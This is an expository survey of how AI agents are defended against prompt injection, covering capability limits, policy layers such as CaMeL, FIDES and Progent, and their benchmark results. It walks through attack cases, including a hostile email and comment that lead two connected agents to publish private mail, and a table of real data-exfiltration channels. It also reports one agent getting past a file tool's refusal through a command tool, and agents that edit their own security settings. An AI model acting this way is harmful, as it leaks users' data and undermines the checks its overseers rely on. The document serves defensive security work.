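An office that updates its agent's model can keep relying on old security results if those results never depended on the model. Developers have tried to achieve this by limiting which abilities an agent has at the same time, or by putting an ordinary program between the model and its tools to check every action against fixed rules.

### Limits on combined abilities

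Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three capabilities:

- access to the user's private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that someone could use to steal data.

Willison, the software developer who had coined the term "prompt injection", advised people who connect tools themselves never to combine all three capabilities. A vendor can fix a vulnerability in its own product, but it can't protect a customer who later connects that product to others.

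Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three without starting a new session with an empty context, the agent must not act autonomously. It needs supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check.

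The two lists differ in the third item. Willison's covers only communication that could leak data. Meta's also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment, so its rule addresses sabotage as well as theft.

The office's email agent has all three properties, since it reads private mail, strangers write some of that mail, and it sends replies. Meta describes three ways to fix such an agent. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, work without any sensitive data, or send a message only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

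Applying these rules takes much less work than testing every configuration. With 20 optional tools, the office records the three properties once for each tool, and a program can then check any of the about one million possible sets. The program has to check the whole set, not just pairs of tools.

The rules also cover what an agent could do, whether or not its model would. *When Safe Skills Collide* reports that nine models given the same skills and request ranged from carrying out the whole harmful sequence to refusing almost every time. A capability rule forbids that combination of skills for all nine. The office loses some agents that would have behaved well, but it doesn't have to rely on models to refuse.

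### Two agents and a shared document

The following example is the author's own. A mail agent reads an office's private mail and writes a daily summary in a document the staff share. A web agent reads the document and posts company news on a public website.

Each agent passes Willison's test on its own. The mail agent has private data and untrusted content but no outward communication, because the document it writes to is internal. The web agent communicates outward, but it can't open the mailbox and takes its text from that internal document. Yet a stranger could send an email that manipulates the mail agent into copying a private message into the document, along with text that leads the web agent to publish it.

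Meta's rule stops this version, because writing to a document changes state and the mail agent therefore has all three properties. Suppose the office responds by letting the mail agent read only messages from colleagues. Suppose also that the web agent reads the public's comments on its posts. A reviewer who looks at each agent separately might record the following:

| | [A] Untrusted input | [B] Private data | [C] State change or communication |
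|---|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Web agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each agent now passes Meta's rule, but a hostile comment could get the web agent to publish the document, including any private information the mail agent has put there. A careful reviewer would have given the web agent property [B], but doing so requires knowing what the mail agent writes, so nobody can classify the web agent correctly by examining it alone.

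This resembles cascading, because each part passes its own check and the harm is visible only when someone traces the information across the connection. But in the National Computer Security Center's example, the attacker had to defeat two systems. Here he needs to manipulate only the web agent, because the mail agent puts private information in the document as part of its normal work. Officials also had a sensitivity level for each link, whereas Meta's rule has no label for the document.

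The office could instead add up the properties of all connected agents, as in the last row of the table. Like the nesting condition, this test ignores the direction of the links, so it rejects some safe arrangements. If the document carried text only from the web agent to the mail agent, private mail could not reach the website through it, but the test would still reject the pair because together they have all three properties.

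*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that no certificate for individual agents can solve the problem. Suppose mail agent M₁ and web agent W₁ are dangerous together, but M₁ is safe with another web agent, W₂, and W₁ is safe with another mail agent, M₂. If a pair were safe exactly when both members had the certificate, the two safe pairs would require all four agents to have it. M₁ and W₁ would then both have it despite being dangerous together, so no such certificate can exist.

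The proof applies only to a certificate that must approve every safe pair. A stricter certificate could exclude W₁ and lose its safe pairing with M₂, much as restrictiveness excludes some harmless components. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* also considers a monitor that reads every agent's context, which would reduce the problem to that of a single agent. This is difficult because the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety mechanisms.

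### Connected tools that leaked data

In 2025, researchers found that GitHub's official tool server for agents had all three of Willison's capabilities. It could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code repositories, and publish proposed changes to code. An attacker who filed a report could therefore get private material published.

In other cases, the developers had restricted outward communication but had missed a channel. Willison collected these reports, among others:

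| Product | Date of report | The overlooked way out |
|---|---|---|
| Notion 3.0 | September 2025 | The web search tool also accepted web addresses, which could carry data to an outside server |
| Salesforce AgentForce | September 2025 | The list of trusted sites included an expired domain, which the researchers registered |
| Google Antigravity | November 2025 | The list of permitted sites included one that lets anyone record incoming requests |
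| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | The list of permitted sites included Anthropic's own file service, where an attacker could have an account |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | May 2026 | The agent could email its own user without approval, and opening the email could load images from outside servers |

The Microsoft case is a composition failure of the kind the Center warned about. An agent that can email only its user seems unable to communicate externally, and it is normal for a mail program to load images, but together the agent and the mail program form a channel to the outside. A developer who applied either rule to the agent alone could easily have recorded that it had no such channel.

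OpenAI restricted the same capability in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that became available in June 2026. The setting limits the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker, but it doesn't stop hostile text from reaching the model, so the model may still give a wrong answer. Willison approved of the design because the limits don't depend on an AI model's judgement, but he inferred that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection against a determined attacker.

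### CaMeL: planning before reading

Many useful tasks need all three capabilities. For these tasks, developers have designed agents in which an ordinary program, the *policy layer*, decides whether to allow each action.

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. The privileged model never sees that text and refers to it only by a name, such as "summary 1".

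Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design and proposed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates the gap with a request to send Bob a document. The quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from some meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, it may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without detecting the change.

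CaMeL handles such a request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program might say to open the notes, extract Bob's address, fetch the document and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for a value in a fixed format, such as an email address.
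4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their history, so the address carries a tag showing that it came from the notes.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

Text hidden in the notes can change the address, but it can't add a step to the program. A policy may let the agent send the document only to addresses the user already trusts. The agent can ask the user about any other address.

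Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack messaging environments, with attacks hidden in the data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites published results in which CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as the undefended agent.

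The delay may matter more to an office than the cost. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that reviewing ten emails can take over ten seconds. It suggests reusing plans already known to be safe, and replacing the quarantined model with simple programs where the data has a regular format. In internal tests, these two changes cut the delay and the amount of text by up to half.

A more basic limit is that CaMeL plans before it reads any untrusted data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the two-model design to agents that operate a computer's screen, notes that such designs can't perform a task whose steps are written in untrusted data. An example is "Do what the client asks in her latest email."

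More open-ended tests expose this weakness. *AgentDyn* (2026) re-tested CaMeL and other defences on tasks that change as the agent works, and found that agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, so they finished fewer tasks. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks in any setting. *DRIFT* has an interest in that result because it presents a rival defence, but it acknowledges that every defence did poorly on them, including its own.

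### FIDES: labels on everything the agent reads

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the planning model see some results as it works. Every piece of data has an *integrity* label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a *confidentiality* label, which is the set of people who may read the data.

When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if every part is trusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one file, and Bob, Carl and Dina may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a summary of both.

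The policy layer applies two main rules before a tool call:

1. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if both the decision to take it and the values it uses are trusted.
2. A message may go to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people allowed to read its contents.

The first rule would soon leave an ordinary agent unable to do anything, because everything its model writes after reading one stranger's email counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results from the planning model and gives it only a name for each. If the planning model needs information from a hidden result, it can have a second model answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no.

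These labels would solve the problem of the two agents and the shared document. If the mail agent's summary kept the label "staff only", the second rule would stop the web agent from posting it, because the label excludes the public. Both agents would have to use the same labels and keep them attached in the document, as the TNI required of computers on a network.

With the rules switched off, 152 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the rules on, none succeeded against either. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed without attacks, using the model GPT-4o:

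| Environment | Ordinary agent, rules off | Ordinary agent, rules on | FIDES, rules on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

With the rules on, FIDES completed an average of 50 per cent of tasks across the four environments, and the ordinary agent completed 42 per cent. Without the rules, the ordinary agent completed 84 per cent. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, but these figures don't seem to support that. Their results were better with a stronger model, o1, with which FIDES completed only 6.3 per cent fewer tasks than the ordinary agent when the rules were off.

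Many of the failures were intentional. About 44 per cent of the banking tasks and 43 per cent of the Slack tasks required the agent to choose its actions based on what it read. In several banking tasks, for example, the agent was told to follow instructions in a file, which the first rule forbids when the file is untrusted.

The absence of successful attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This is a reasonable way to compare designs, but the labels then reflect advance knowledge of where the attacks will be. An office has to label its data without that knowledge. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

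### Attackers who know the defence

Narisetty and colleagues recall that twelve earlier defences relied on training the model or detecting hostile text, and that over 90 per cent of attacks succeeded against most of them once the attackers adapted. They argue that researchers have not yet tested policy layers as thoroughly.

Progent checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a set of rules. In a test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An attack designed to get past Progent succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. Progent also lowered the share of completed tasks from 45 to 27 per cent.

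This is encouraging but weak evidence. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that sells agent security, their results had not been peer reviewed, and they tried only one kind of adaptive attack. They suggest that disguising the hostile text may have made the agent less likely to follow it, in which case the low figure reflects a poor attack as well as a good defence.

### Whether the guarantee holds whatever the model does

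A policy layer beneath a model resembles a TCB subset beneath an untrusted database. For Tinto's argument to apply, the model must reach its tools only through the policy layer, the model must be unable to alter that layer, and evaluators must have analysed the layer completely.

An agent can meet the first two requirements. Suppose the policy is that no message may go to an unlisted address. If the interpreter is the only route to the mail tool, and the model can't change the interpreter, the list or the labels, then the policy holds even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. The office can therefore install a new model without analyzing this policy again, although it should retest how well the agent does its job.

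In practice, an agent can often use one tool to get around the restrictions on another. The file tools in Google's Antigravity refused to open protected files, but the agent got around this with another tool that ran general commands. An agent that can edit its own security settings breaks the second requirement, as did the configuration attacks in Bai and colleagues' tests.

The third requirement is easier to approach for an interpreter than for a model, because an interpreter has a specification. Even so, researchers have found errors in CaMeL's interpreter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) provides a formal language for describing such agents and how information flows through them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) discusses two of its criticisms of CaMeL. The interpreter misses some indirect ways in which one value depends on another, and retrying failed programs can reveal information, because whether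 a program fails may depend on private data.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to groups of agents. The extended system doesn't retry, so it avoids the second problem, but it still has the first. The paper leaves covert channels to future work.

The information-flow guarantee is deliberately incomplete. Suppose an agent opens a public web page only if a private file mentions redundancies. The page's owner learns something about the file, although no labelled text has left the office. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two similar leaks in CaMeL. FIDES controls direct copying of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues decided against full noninterference because it would in effect forbid the agent from taking any publicly visible action after using a tool that might read secrets.

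Some designs also contain the equivalent of a trusted subject. A policy in FIDES may let the planning model act on a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text, because one bit is unlikely to carry an attack. This is sensible for a single question, but ten such answers let an attacker choose among 1,024 (2¹⁰) courses of action, so someone has to examine what those choices can do. Progent goes further by having a model write and update its rules. The program that checks each call is still predictable, but part of the policy now depends on the model's output.

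### Policies that are not about permitted flows

A policy layer can check whether a payment's details come from a trusted source, but not whether they are correct. Suppose the office asks its agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The amount has to come from the invoice, which an outsider wrote. The agent can't pay if the policy blocks untrusted amounts, but the supplier can overcharge if the policy allows them.

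Flow rules also cannot protect the user from a misleading summary. An email may cause the quarantined model to leave out a warning, but the summary still goes to someone entitled to read it, so no flow rule is broken. Debenedetti and colleagues explicitly excluded such harms from CaMeL's aims. The same applies to a rude or false email sent to a permitted address.

Other rules don't concern flows but are still easy to enforce. The policy layer can enforce "Send no more than ten messages a day" just by keeping a count. Costa and colleagues note that their design could check the whole history of actions in this way. Like the Center's access rules, these rules are safety properties.

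Requiring the agent to finish its work, a liveness property, is harder. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, to CaMeL. The aim is to verify that a program meets its requirements before the interpreter runs it, including requirements that some step eventually happens.

### When users approve exceptions

Both CaMeL and Meta's rule let a person approve an action that they would otherwise block. The guarantee then depends on that person, much as the separation of levels depends on a trusted subject.

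An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 suggests that this check can be very weak. The company had 1,053 paid testers use a coding agent that asked for permission as it worked, and one request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command. According to Willison, only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. Testers may take less care with a company's test project than with their own files, but this refusal rate is far too low to support a guarantee.

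Anthropic's alternative is an automatic mode that decides for the user. It would have blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in this mode. Willison accepted that this was better than constant requests for approval, but he wanted independent confirmation. The evidence is also statistical, and the mode would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, so it doesn't give the kind of assurance a policy layer offers.

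A stricter policy doesn't necessarily help, because it produces more requests, and people who see many requests read each one less carefully. An office would do better to list its regular correspondents in advance, so that a request to write to an unknown address is rare enough for someone to read it.

### Standards for agent security

On 8 January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for public comment in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). MeriTalk, a trade news outlet, reported that the centre was developing evaluation methods, guidelines and best practices, and wanted to know how companies measure and improve the security of their agents. The centre was concerned about attacks including hijacking and hidden backdoors. A request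 for information sets no requirements, so nobody can evaluate an agent against it.

Narisetty and colleagues cite guidance on prompt injection from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security. OWASP warns that a model used to screen text for attacks is itself open to attack.

Meta has suggested that tools using the Model Context Protocol declare which of Meta's three properties they have, so that software can check a combination automatically. The declarations would serve a similar purpose to the letters the Center gave network components. They would have the same weakness unless they also described what passes between the tools, since the web agent's letters were wrong only because of what the mail agent wrote.

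*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for new standards for evaluating groups of agents as whole systems. It acknowledges that evaluators would first have to decide where such a system ends, which is difficult when the agents and the links between them may change during use.
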